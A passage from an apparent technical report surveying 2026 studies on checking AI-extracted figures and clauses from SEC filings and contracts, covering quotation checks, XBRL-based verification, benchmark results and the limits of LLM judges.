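Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues describe a looser rule in *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026). They used a language model to label events in 292,984 8-Ks, the reports that US companies must file within four business days of a major event. Their code splits each of the model's quotations into overlapping runs of four words and accepts the quotation if at least 40% of the runs appear in the filing. They say this makes a fabricated quotation impossible, but a quotation could pass with a crucial word changed. If a model quoted clause 8.2 with "$50,000,000" in place of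 "$5,000,000", 19 of the quotation's 23 runs would still match.

Even an exact quotation may not support the label attached to it. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, rated 72.6% of the event labels correct. The event was missing from the filing in only 1.6% of cases. Most of the other errors were real events put in the wrong category, such as a spin-off labelled as complete when the company had only signed the agreement.

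Dolphin and colleagues then had a separate model call read each quotation with the definition of its category and score the match from 1 to 5. The judge found that 96% of the labels that scored 5 were correct, compared with 12% of those that scored 1. When the extracting model scored its own labels as it wrote them, it gave about three-quarters of them the top score, so its scores were much less useful. The separate call reads only the quoted part of the document, though, so it can't detect an exception elsewhere.

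Quotation checks also reject correct answers. In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) describes a model's response about the risks in a 10-K from Skyworks Solutions. Four of its 32 quotations about risk factors ran across bullet points and failed the check. The program then rejected the whole response, including a record of an economic shock that had passed its own checks. When the program rejected whole responses this way, only 77.6% of 12,398 filings had usable answers about current and past shocks from all four models in the study. When it checked each part of a response separately, the share rose to 98.6%.

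The lost filings tended to be older and have longer risk sections, so the rule also biased the sample. A checker should abstain when an answer is rejected rather than record it as "not mentioned".

Replacing a failed quotation with the closest text in the source is risky too. In a companion study that Gun cites, two readers reviewed 100 such replacements. They agreed that 74 kept the meaning, 7 changed it and 2 were unclear, and they disagreed about the other 17.

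### Wrong figures that pass every check

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) measured how often wrong figures get past these checks. Its test, Filing-Evidence, has 1,000 questions about 90 recent 10-K and 10-Q filings from 45 large US companies. Each question names an item, a company and a period, and comes with three pages from the filing. One of the pages has the answer for 875 questions, but none does for the other 125, where the right response is "not found". The answer key comes from the companies' XBRL tags.

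The model has to give a value, its scale, a page number and a quotation. A program then tests four things:

1. The answer has the right format.
2. The cited page is one of the three.
3. The quotation appears word for word on that page.
4. The value appears in the quotation.

Nandula tested ten open models from ten developers, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card (7 to 21 billion parameters). Each model answered the questions directly, and then had one retry for any answer that failed a test. Models with a reasoning mode also answered in that mode. These four show the range of results:

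| Model | Correct, direct | Wrong but passed | Correct, with retry | Wrong but passed | Correct, with reasoning | Wrong but passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 36 | 84.5% | 36 | 74.6% | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 112 | 77.4% | 118 | 80.7% | 56 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% | 110 | 73.0% | 111 | 82.3% | 61 |
| Phi-4 | 57.3% | 151 | 60.8% | 167 | – | – |

"Correct" is the share of the 875 answerable questions that the model got right with evidence that passed. "Wrong but passed" is the number of wrong values that passed all four tests, per 1,000 questions. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest "Correct" score in any set-up, at 84.5%. "Wrong but passed" ranged from 16 to 167.

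That number leaves out figures the models invented for the 125 questions with no answer. When the models answered directly, 73 of these invented figures also passed. With them included, about one in six of the figures that passed every test was wrong. The rate was about one in 20 for Qwen3.5-9B and nearly one in four for Phi-4, so the choice of model matters a lot even with the same checks.

When the models answered directly, 944 wrong values for answerable questions passed the checks. Of these, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were for the wrong item. For example, the line "Total 400 424" in the Supplier's accounts gives figures for both years but no unit, so the checks would pass either $400 million or $424 as the answer for 2025.

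A real example comes from a Bank of America 10-Q. The question asked for the net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025. Qwen3.5-9B cited page 48 and quoted this line:

> Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145

The model answered −2,874, in millions, but the right figure was 3,145. Quarterly reports usually list figures for the latest quarter, the same quarter a year earlier, the year to date, and the same months a year earlier. The filing was probably the one for September 2026, in which case the model gave the 2026 figure instead of the 2025 one. The wrong answer still passed all four tests because the quotation was exact and contained the number.

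Nandula suggests that a stronger checker could require the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units, then test whether they apply to the figure. But for 30 of the questions, the page has no statement of units to quote. Leaving those questions out lowers the share of scale and unit errors only from 57% to 54%.

The models did best on current figures in the main financial statements, where they got 79.2% right. They got 46.0% right for business segments and 41.4% for numbers in prose, which is a concern for checking memos that rely on management's commentary. Some apparent errors may be faults in the test, since an AI assistant reviewed the test's quality. In the final round, the assistant approved 98 of 100 sampled questions.

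### Retrying and reasoning

Retrying never reduced the number of wrong values that passed, because the program asked for a second answer only when the first had failed a test. Wrong values that had already passed stayed in the results, and retries could only add more. If a model is told that its value isn't in the quotation, it can fix this by quoting a different line that contains the value, whether or not the value is right.

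Across the ten models, retrying added 204 correct answers and 79 wrong ones that passed. About 28% of the newly accepted answers were wrong, compared with 15% of those accepted on the first attempt (both rates exclude questions with no answer). A firm that uses retries should be more suspicious of an answer that passes on the second attempt than of one that passes on the first.

Reasoning works differently because it applies to every question, including those where a direct answer would be wrong but pass. It presumably lets the model work out which column belongs to which period and what the units are. For the five ranked models with a reasoning mode, the number of wrong values that passed fell by 31% to 56%.

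The models also generated 8 to 67 times as much text. Qwen3.5-9B reached its 8,192-token limit on 180 questions and often gave no usable answer, which is why its overall accuracy fell. On the answerable questions it finished, it got 85.1% right, compared with 84.4% when it answered the same questions directly.

### Results from larger models

Larger models may do much better on Filing-Evidence, but the closest results for them come from tests with different tasks. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on annual reports in English, French and Greek. In one task, a model saw a group of marked figures and chose the accounting concept they shared from four options. The eight commercial and larger open models got this right 97.3% to 99.4% of the time.

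The second task gave each model a concept, such as revenue, and asked for every matching figure in the same passages. On average, about 8 of 41 figures matched. Even in groups where they had recognised the concept, models missed at least one matching figure 26.6% to 41.9% of the time. The top of that range overstates the problem, because it comes from a Qwen model that gave no valid answer for about a third of the groups. The figures that models did select were mostly right.

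A checker that extracts this year's revenue but not last year's can't test a claim about revenue growth. However, the commercial models in this test were mostly cheaper ones and ran with reasoning turned off, so current AI can do better than these results.

Agents that do financial work also make errors that a quotation check should catch. *FinVerify* (2026) classifies 190 errors made by such agents. In 76% of them, a value or field was missing from the cited source or inconsistent with it. Another 17% involved the wrong definition, formula or interpretation, and the remaining 7% were errors of period, comparability or arithmetic. Nandula found that most errors involve scales and columns, but counted only those left after a quotation check, so the two findings are compatible.

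### Mistakes that several models share

Another safeguard is to run several models and accept the answers they agree on. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), Gun tested this on debt covenants, the conditions lenders impose on borrowers, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Four open models searched the same passages from 15,600 10-K filings for numerical limits. Two stronger models then read 420 of the filings in full.

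An estimated 5% of the filings in which all four models found no limit did have one. All four models missed the limit in about one in eight of the filings that had one. A system that asked a person to review a filing only when the models disagreed would never have sent these filings to a reviewer.

All 16 of these shared misses in the stronger models' sample came from rules that applied to every model. In five, the program had not selected the relevant passage. In eight, the prompt had not asked for that kind of clause. In two, the limit was a formula, which the program did not count as a number. In the last, all four models correctly extracted a minimum interest coverage ratio of 2:1, but the sentence ran across a page break. Their quotations left out the page number and header in the middle, so the quotation check rejected them.

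The 5% estimate depends on a broad definition of a limit. It falls to about 1% if we count only plain tests that the borrower must keep meeting. Gun acknowledges that the stronger models may also have missed some limits.

Using different models does not make their errors independent. Gun gave twelve decision models the same 500 documents and compared their answers with those of a stronger model. If two models were each wrong on 10% of documents and their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 1%. In Gun's test, pairs of models both differed from the stronger model about 5.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap could come from the stronger model's mistakes, but correcting seven that Gun found made almost no difference. The overlap is a reason to be cautious about systems such as GauntletScore that rely on agreement between models.

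### An answer key for contracts

The main labelled dataset for contract terms is *CUAD*, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021). It contains 510 commercial contracts that companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training highlighted the passages most relevant to 41 types of clause, such as governing law, non-compete and cap on liability. Three more annotators checked each of the 13,101 labels.

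Even with a careful answer key, scores depend on what counts as a match. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the set of words in the extraction, *A*, with the set in the annotators' passage, *B*, and accept the extraction if

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\ge 0.5$$

Suppose the annotators highlighted the whole of clause 8.2 and a model's extraction stopped at "Contract Year". The extraction contains 15 of the clause's 25 different words, so *J* is 0.6 and the extraction counts as a match, even though it omits the exception for confidentiality.

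*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) would count the same extraction as a miss, because its main score requires an extraction to cover the whole highlighted passage. Of the 19 models it tested, GPT-4.1 mini had the highest F1 score, 0.644. The models date from 2025, and the score does not penalise including too much text around the clause.

Models also have to recognise when a clause is absent. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) tested an older model that its developers had fine-tuned on CUAD, with thresholds set to find as many clauses as possible. It found 82.2% of the annotated passages, but also returned text for 45.4% of the questions where the annotators had highlighted nothing. It never returned anything for source code escrow clauses, so it was correct on every contract without such a clause but missed all five passages in the one contract that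 had them.

### What a 52% error rate measures

For the much larger audit in *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli asked four models to extract all 41 types of clause from the 510 contracts in CUAD, three times each. This produced 249,252 results from about 20,900 distinct questions. Gemini 3 Flash reported a clause in 19.1% of cases where the annotators had found none, compared with 7.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. But Llama missed 18.0% of the clauses that were present, compared with 4.5% for Gemini.

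When a model found a clause that was present, an LLM judge compared its text with the annotators' passage. The table gives the share that did not match:

| Model | Numeric | Obligation | Factual | Temporal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.5% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.3% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 29.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 29.0% | 52.1% |
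| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 73.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% | 56.5% |

The paper summarises these results as a hallucination rate of about 52%, but that figure does not measure what share of the models' statements about the contracts are false. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged all the answers, and Yadav and Gurugubelli did not validate its verdicts against human judgments. The judge saw only the model's answer and the annotators' passage, not the contract, and was told to fail an answer if either text had an exception or condition that the other lacked.

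If the annotators had highlighted clause 8.2 only as far as "Contract Year", a model that copied out the entire clause would fail for including the exception, while a model that wrongly dropped the exception would pass. The models' instructions make the first outcome more likely, because they require every relevant passage, including exceptions and cross-references. The annotations in some CUAD categories also vary in length, from a company's name to a whole phrase, which is partly why *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal tests, left CUAD out.

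The judge's reasons for failing answers suggest that few mismatches were plainly wrong values. It attributed 62% to 71% of them to a difference in scope. For GPT-5.2, extra and missing conditions made up another 26%. That leaves at most 12% for wrong numbers, dates, duties and everything else, or about 6% of the clauses that GPT-5.2 correctly detected. The judge gave only one reason per answer, so an answer failed for scope may also contain a wrong number. Still, the estimated error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error.

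The scoring may also explain part of the gap between types of clause. Two people will usually highlight the same words for a date, because it has a clear beginning and end, but they are less likely to do so for an obligation with conditions in several places. The "numeric" type consists of whole clauses, such as liability caps and minimum orders, so an answer can fail even if its number is right.

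Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that models fill in typical amounts from their training, such as caps of $5 million or $10 million. That may happen, but the mismatch rate alone can't establish it. The prompt's definition of a liability cap is also confusing, because it first includes time limits for bringing claims and then requires an explicit maximum amount or formula.

### Added and dropped conditions

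To measure whether a model tends to add conditions or drop them, Yadav and Gurugubelli define a Risk Direction Index:

$$\text{RDI}=\frac{p_{\text{extra}}-p_{\text{missing}}}{100}$$

Here *p*ₑₓₜᵣₐ and *p*ₘᵢₛₛᵢₙ𝗀 are the percentages of mismatches that the judge attributed to an extra condition and to a missing one. GPT-5.2 had 21.0% extra and 4.9% missing, so its index is +0.161. Qwen3-32B had 3.5% extra and 23.7% missing, so its index is −0.202. The two models have almost the same overall mismatch rate, so the index is useful for choosing between them.

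The evidence that Qwen drops conditions is stronger than the evidence that GPT-5.2 invents them. The annotators' passages come from the contract, so if a passage includes a condition that the answer lacks, the model has left out something real. But GPT-5.2 may have found its extra conditions elsewhere in the contract, outside the annotators' passages. Searching the contract for the added words would quickly settle many of these cases.

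The index also excludes clauses that a model invents. It does not reflect how many mismatches the model has, so a model with very few errors could have the same index as one with thousands.

### Debate between model roles

Yadav and Gurugubelli then tried to reduce the errors of another model, Gemma 4 26B, on 120 of the contracts. They gave copies of it different roles. A Skeptic challenged each extraction, for example on whether an amount was in the contract or was just a typical value. A Supporter defended the extraction with quotations. A Verifier searched the contract independently, and a Judge made the final decision. The system could add a clause only if the Verifier and the debate both supported it, and could not delete one that the Verifier had confirmed.

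The number of invented clauses fell 45%, from 524 to 287. The share of real clauses that the system missed fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%, so the system did not invent fewer clauses just by reporting fewer overall. This result is more reliable than the 52% because it depends on whether the annotators found a clause, not on the LLM judge's comparison of texts, but it comes from a single run.

It is less clear that the debate caused the improvement. The Skeptic and the Supporter agreed in the end on 99.94% of clauses, and 87.9% of the debates finished after one round. The Verifier's search may account for much of the improvement. Yadav and Gurugubelli leave comparisons with simpler prompts and a generic debate to future research, so a firm might get a similar benefit from a single second search for each clause.

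The number of content mismatches barely changed, from 642 to 641. Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute this to the Skeptic and the extractor being the same model, with the same expectations about what contracts contain. The scoring could also explain it. If the annotators' passage stops before an exception and the model correctly includes it, the answer is marked wrong, however carefully the other roles check it against the contract.

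## Recomputing figures and testing whether accounts agree

The Supplier's annual report gives revenue of $400 million for 2024 and $424 million for 2025, but it doesn't state the 6% increase, so the reader has to calculate it. Memos often contain growth rates, margins and ratios that the source documents don't state. To check one, a program has to find the right inputs, choose the right formula and do the arithmetic. Computers rarely get the arithmetic wrong, so most mistakes come from the inputs or the formula.

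The same arithmetic can check whether a set of accounts is consistent with itself. If the parts of a total don't add up to it, and rounding doesn't explain the gap, something is wrong or missing.

### What XBRL gives a checker

A tagged figure in an XBRL filing is called a *fact*. The Supplier's total revenue might have these tags:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Concept | Revenues |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
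| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 424,000,000 |
| Decimals | −6 (accurate to the nearest million) |
| Dimensions | None (the whole company) |

Product revenue of $330 million would have the same concept, period and unit, plus a dimension identifying the product line. Each fact includes its own period and full value, so a program that reads correct tags avoids most of the unit and column errors that models make when extracting figures from tables.

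Most concepts come from a public dictionary of US accounting terms, the US-GAAP taxonomy, and companies can add their own. As *Herculean* (2026), a set of tests for financial AI agents, describes, a filing consists of six linked documents. One contains the facts. Another, the *calculation linkbase*, records which items the company adds or subtracts to reach each total. Each link has a weight *w* of +1 or −1, so a total *T* with components *x*ᵢ should satisfy

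$$T=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

In Apple's accounts for the 2025 financial year, gross profit is revenue minus the cost of goods sold, in millions of dollars: 416,161 − 220,960 = 195,201.

*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a failed check. A filing reports total assets of 100, but its current and noncurrent assets are 60 and 45, which add up to 105. The program can report the gap of 5, but the sum alone can't show which of the three figures is wrong.

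### How VeriFin checks an answer

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, use these tags to check numbers that language models give in answer to questions about filings. One of their questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in 2025. The check has four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes a plan that names the measure, period, unit, inputs and formula.
2. The program matches each input to a filed fact with the right concept, period and unit, and takes the value from that fact. Here the inputs are research and development (34,550) and selling, general and administrative costs (27,601).
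3. The program looks for the formula in a source other than the answer. It accepts an operation spelled out in the question, the filing's calculation links, a registry of standard definitions or a definition in the filing's text.
4. A solver called Z3 tests whether the facts, the formula and the answer can all be true together.

The condition that Z3 tests is

$$\Phi=\bigwedge_i (x_i=m_i^{*})\;\wedge\;(\hat v=f(x))\;\wedge\;(|\hat v-v_c|\le\tau)$$

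The symbol ∧ means "and". Each input *x*ᵢ must equal its filed value *m*ᵢ*, the formula *f* must give the expected value *v̂*, and the claimed value *v*꜀ must be within a tolerance τ of *v̂*. The tolerance is half the smallest unit the filing reports, which is $0.5 million for Apple.

The expected value is 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151. If a model's answer is $62,151 million, the difference is zero and VeriFin returns "verified". If the answer is $57,467 million, which is the 2024 figure, the difference is 4,684 and VeriFin returns "violated". VeriFin abstains if it can't find one of the inputs or an accepted source for the formula.

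Once the inputs and formula are fixed, the last step is simple arithmetic. Z3 is more useful when a check fails, because it identifies which conditions conflict, and the program can pass this information back to the model. On the main test, three models corrected 41% to 57% of their rejected wrong answers on the first try with this information. With only a general request to try again, they corrected 7% to 26%. The comparison is rough because Hall and colleagues tested the two approaches on different sets of answers.

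Memos would need a different tolerance. "Apple's operating expenses were $62.2 billion" is a fair rounding, but the rule as written would reject it because it is $49 million away from the exact figure. A better rule would base the tolerance on the precision of the claim. A figure rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion can be off by up to $50 million, so this one would just pass.

### What VeriFin's results show

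Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. They wrote the largest set, XBRLFiling, themselves, with 600 questions about the 10-Ks of 28 US companies. The other two are selections from existing tests, with 67 questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA. VeriFin never accepted an answer known to be wrong. The results for two of the models, with some counts worked out from the published rates, are:

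| Model and test | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, XBRLFiling | 304 | 63 | 0 | 231 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B, FinanceBench | 24 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Qwen3-30B, TAT-DQA | 196 | 73 | 0 | 52 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5, XBRLFiling | 560 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, FinanceBench | 34 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5, TAT-DQA | 282 | 28 | 0 | 13 | 80 |

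(Two of GPT-5.5's FinanceBench answers are missing because Hall and colleagues could not settle whether they were right.)

VeriFin's most impressive result was for Qwen3-30B on XBRLFiling. VeriFin accepted 304 of the model's right answers and no wrong ones, while an LLM judge accepted 166 right answers and 87 wrong ones. But the judge seems to have been the same fairly small model that wrote the answers, so it was not a strong baseline.

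GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers on XBRLFiling. Its LLM judge accepted one of them and VeriFin accepted none, but three errors are too few to show much about how reliably VeriFin catches them. Of the 40 answers that VeriFin rejected, 37 were right, so a person reviewing the rejections would have found about one real error in every 13.

In their introduction, Hall and colleagues also report that four other methods accepted between 6 and 92 of the same 92 wrong answers. The total of 92 matches the number of wrong answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, but their detailed comparison leaves out that model, so it is unclear how many each method accepted.

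XBRLFiling is also an unusually favourable test. Hall and colleagues built its questions from the calculation links in the filings, and VeriFin looks up its formulas in the same links. It abstained on at most 2.7% of those questions, whichever model had answered them. On FinanceBench it abstained on 18% to 51%, and on TAT-DQA on 20% to 38%. (These figures include cases where the model gave no usable answer.)

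Even those two tests were easier than ordinary work. Hall and colleagues kept only numerical questions, and for TAT-DQA they also required a matching filing with XBRL tags. VeriFin's registry has 59 measures, 19 of them included specifically for FinanceBench. VeriFin would probably abstain more often on an unfiltered memo.

Much of VeriFin's safety comes from abstaining. On TAT-DQA, the LLM judge accepted 31 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers. VeriFin accepted none of these, but it rejected only 13 wrong answers in total, so it must have abstained on at least 18 of the 31. Abstaining is a good way to avoid a false accept, but someone still has to check those answers.

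The solver's guarantee holds only if the program has found the right facts. If VeriFin used Apple's 2024 inputs by mistake, it would calculate 31,370 + 26,097 = 57,467, then verify the wrong answer above and reject the right one. Hall and colleagues found a case in which the program rejected a correct 2025 answer because it had checked it against 2026 facts. In another, it confused the value of property and equipment after depreciation with the value before.

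Such a mistake would usually cause a false accept only if the answer and the check went wrong in the same way, so false accepts should be less common than false rejections. But language models write both the answer and the plan for checking it, and Gun's work on contracts and filings showed that different models often make the same mistakes.

### When the tags are wrong

A checker that takes its values from tags will also accept errors in the tags. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) describes tagging errors as still common in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

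The Data Quality Committee of XBRL US, a non-profit that promotes the standard, publishes automatic tests for tagged filings. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 violations of three kinds of test, from 548 filings by 319 companies. The tests detect values with the wrong sign, totals that disagree with their breakdown (by division, for example), and totals that disagree with the calculation links. Because the collection includes only known violations, it can't be used to estimate how common tagging errors are or how often a checker would raise a false alarm on a sound filing.

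For each violation, a system had to give the value the company reported and the value the rules implied. A program that ran fixed checks without a language model got both right in 86.7% of cases. In AuditFlow, two AI agents investigate the filing and can run the same checks. A third, which has no tools, reviews their reports. AuditFlow got both values right in 87.7% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84.0% with GPT-6.1-sol, so the agents improved on the fixed checks by at most one percentage point.

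Removing the checks reduced accuracy far more. In a sample of 300 cases, it fell from 88.7% to 62.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1-sol. Current models can do sums, but in this test they were much more reliable when ordinary code did the checking.

None of the three tests would catch every bad tag. For example, a company might tag a profit figure that excludes minority shareholders' share as one that includes it. The sign would be right, and the totals might still add up. Comparing each tagged value with the printed table would catch a mistyped number, but not this error, because the number is correct.

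### Measures that a company defines for itself

Companies also report measures of their own, such as "adjusted operating profit" or "organic growth". US rules generally keep these out of the audited financial statements, the main part of a filing that companies tag, so a claim about one often has no tagged fact to match. A company can create its own tag for an item in its statements, but a program can't determine from the tag's name how the company calculated the figure.

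Suppose the Supplier has an operating profit of $40 million, adds back $6 million of restructuring costs and $4 million of share-based pay, and reports an adjusted operating profit of $50 million. A checker could confirm the $50 million from the Supplier's table of adjustments. If it used a standard definition that adds back only restructuring costs, it would get $46 million and reject a correct claim. VeriFin can take a formula from the filing's text, but it should abstain if the text doesn't define the measure clearly.

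Comparisons between companies are harder to check. The claim "The Supplier's adjusted profit was higher than its competitor's" may match the figures in both companies' reports even if only the Supplier adds back share-based pay. The two profit figures would then measure different things.

Ordinary terms can also have more than one definition. Apple's operating expenses are $62,151 million under the definition in VeriFin's example, but $283,111 million if the writer includes the cost of goods sold. A checker needs the writer's definition to determine whether either figure is wrong.

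### Choosing a check for each type of claim

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, describe a checker that works from the text and tables of a filing. It sorts claims into six types and uses a different check for each. The examples here are about the Supplier:

| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue was $424 million | Match the value to a table cell |
| Temporal | Services revenue fell in 2025 | Extract and compare the period |
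| Entity-attribute | Ann Lee is the finance director | Match the person to the role |
| Comparative | Product revenue grew 10% | Redo the comparison |
| Regulatory | The filing meets a named SEC rule | Look up the rule |
| Computational | Services made up 22% of revenue | Rebuild the formula and recalculate |

FinGround checks computational claims by picking one of 47 formula templates, finding the inputs in the tables and recalculating the result. For example, a claim of 22.2% passes if the inputs are 94 and 424, because 94 ÷ 424 is 22.2%. Computational claims had the highest error rate of the six claim types, at 28.4%, in a test set of answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

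Guo and colleagues say that checkers which treat all claims alike miss 43% of computational errors. The figure comes from testing only one such checker, based on FActScore, on 200 computational claims. It caught 57% of the errors, while FinGround caught all of them. If the error rate in this sample was also 28.4%, there were about 57 errors, and the FActScore-based checker missed about 24. FinGround also split claims and matched evidence differently, so recalculation may explain only part of the gap, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

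FinGround's perfect score is not typical either. Its F1 score was 98.5% on those 200 claims but 90.2% on computational claims in the wider test. When 24 analysts at a financial firm used it for four weeks, they reported 27 errors that it had missed, more than half of them in computational claims.

Software is particularly weak at catching small errors. On 50 claims with values within 5% of the correct figure, FinGround caught only 71.4%. For recalculated values, FinGround allows a difference of 0.5%, which is about $311 million for Apple's operating expenses. It would therefore accept a claim of $62,400 million, which VeriFin would reject. A stricter tolerance would catch more small errors but also reject more fairly rounded figures.

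### Whether the financial statements agree

Net income appears on both the income statement and the cash flow statement, and the two figures should match. The cash balance at the end of the cash flow statement should match the balance sheet. Panda built FinVerBench to see how well programs can use such relationships to find errors. He took figures from the 10-Ks of 43 large US companies and created altered copies, each with one figure changed, usually by 0.5% to 20%. Including the originals, there are 1,985 sets of statements.

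A simple program that tested 15 relationships between figures caught 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms. It caught every error that broke a link between statements, but only 31% of arithmetic errors within a statement and 14% of inconsistencies between years. At its strictest setting, whether it caught an error depended on whether it had a rule for the figures involved, and the size of the error made little difference.

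Panda made false alarms less likely by leaving out companies whose source data disagreed and calculating some missing figures in a way that made them fit. When he increased the number of rules to 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every unaltered set of statements. Some of the new rules were wrong for incomplete data. One treated capital expenditure as the whole of investing cash flow, although companies also spend on acquisitions and other investments.

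Panda then gave language models 105 of the sets, 43 of them unaltered and 62 with an error. He reports 14 complete runs, each with a different model:

| System | Errors caught | Unaltered sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |
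| Program with 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the unaltered statements. Seven flagged every statement, so they caught all the errors but gave no indication of which statements were wrong. Newer models did not do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged everything, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes.

The models' arithmetic was usually right. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in items that the simplified statement didn't show. Of the model's 41 false alarms, 39 came from a real difference between figures that had a similar harmless explanation, so a calculator would not have prevented them.

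The prompt probably made the problem worse, because it gave the models a checklist of simplified sums to test. Panda also wrote a version that warns that the visible items may not make up the whole total, but he has not tested the models with it. The false alarm rates therefore describe these models with this prompt, and a better prompt might reduce them a lot. A checker that had the company's calculation links, which list the items in each total, would also be less likely to make the mistake about Cisco.

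Rounding also affects the results. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which a model can flag without checking any sums because the rest of the statement uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the share of errors that Claude Sonnet 4 caught fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms.

In real accounts, rounding can also create small gaps that are not errors. Two items of $10.4 million add up to $20.8 million, but after rounding the statement would show 10 + 10 = 21. If a total has *n* components and a company rounds every figure to the nearest million, the gap can be as large as

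$$\frac{n+1}{2}\ \text{million}$$

With nine components, rounding can create a gap of up to $5 million, though the errors mostly cancel out and the gap is usually much smaller. A checker that allows for the largest possible gap will miss real errors below that size. VeriFin's fixed tolerance of half a unit is much stricter, and could reject a company's own total because of rounding.

In 119 of the altered sets, the error was impossible to find because the changed figure was on a line that the statement didn't show. Panda labelled these sets "not enough information" and left them out of the scores. A checker should abstain in such cases, but it can't if the test offers only "consistent" or "inconsistent" as answers.

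### Searching a whole document for errors

A reviewer may also want to find errors without knowing where to look. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this, using 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 inserted errors of 15 kinds. To get credit, a model had to quote the sentence containing the error and correctly name the kind of error.

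GPT-4o had the best F1 score of any model, 48.3%, while two second-year finance students averaged 63.6% on a sample of 100 documents. The models found calculation errors especially hard. GPT-4o scored about 9% on them, and Qwen3-14B, which did best, scored about 19%. One example gives annual demand for artificial hip joints as 285,995 units, made up of 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042. The last number should be 10,428. An ordinary program could find this error immediately if it were given the rule that the three numbers should add up to the first.

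These scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, since He and colleagues ran the GPT models in May 2025. GPT-5 scored 53.4% on a smaller English set of 56 documents. The main test also leaves out balance sheets and income statements, so its scores are better evidence about errors in reports and contracts than about errors in the accounts themselves. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested tables in *SEC-FinTables*, using 103,395 examples, including totals that don't match their parts. They found models had "only partial competence" at detecting the errors.

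Newer models do better on a similar task. Kensho, an AI company owned by the financial data firm S&P Global, had experts insert inconsistencies into documents with a median length of about 60 pages. According to Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 84% of them in 10-Qs, compared with 73% for GPT-5. It found only 60% in bond disclosures, which are longer. These percentages count only the inserted inconsistencies, so they don't show how many false alarms the models raised.

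Experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's reports that didn't match any inserted inconsistency, and judged more than half to be real problems in the original financial documents. The model found about one such problem per document that the authors had apparently missed. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), the paper behind the test, also counts 136 real inconsistencies among 196 reports on 50 research papers. A false alarm rate between a third and a half would be too high for a program that rejected documents automatically, but it may be acceptable to a reviewer, since experts told Kensho that checking just the tables in an annual report takes about four hours.

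A person still has to decide what to correct. If the Supplier's report gives product revenue of $330 million, services revenue of $94 million and a total of $442 million, someone has probably swapped two digits in the total, which should be $424 million. But the total would also be correct if product revenue were $348 million, and someone would need the company's records to tell which figure is wrong.

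## Statements that resist mechanical checking

A program can easily confirm that 330 and 94 add up to 424. It has more trouble confirming that a contract has no non-compete clause, or that a company used "reasonable efforts". Some claims are hard to check because the software has to read the whole document or apply its clauses in the right order, which is an engineering problem that better software can overcome. Other claims turn on the meaning of the text, and two careful lawyers could read every word and still disagree. Better software can't resolve that disagreement because the text doesn't contain the answer.

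A short invented agreement has examples of both. A company called the Host stores data for the Client on these terms:

> 1. "Fees" means the amounts the Client paid for storage in the twelve months before a claim. It excludes payments for support.
> 2. The Host's total liability shall not exceed the Fees.
> 3. Section 2 does not apply to losses that result from the Host's failure to use reasonable efforts to protect the Client's data.
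> 4. Notwithstanding any other provision, the Host shall not be liable for lost profits.
>
> *Amendment, 1 March 2026*
>
> 5. In Section 2, "three times the Fees" replaces "the Fees". The Client may inspect the Host's security records once a year.

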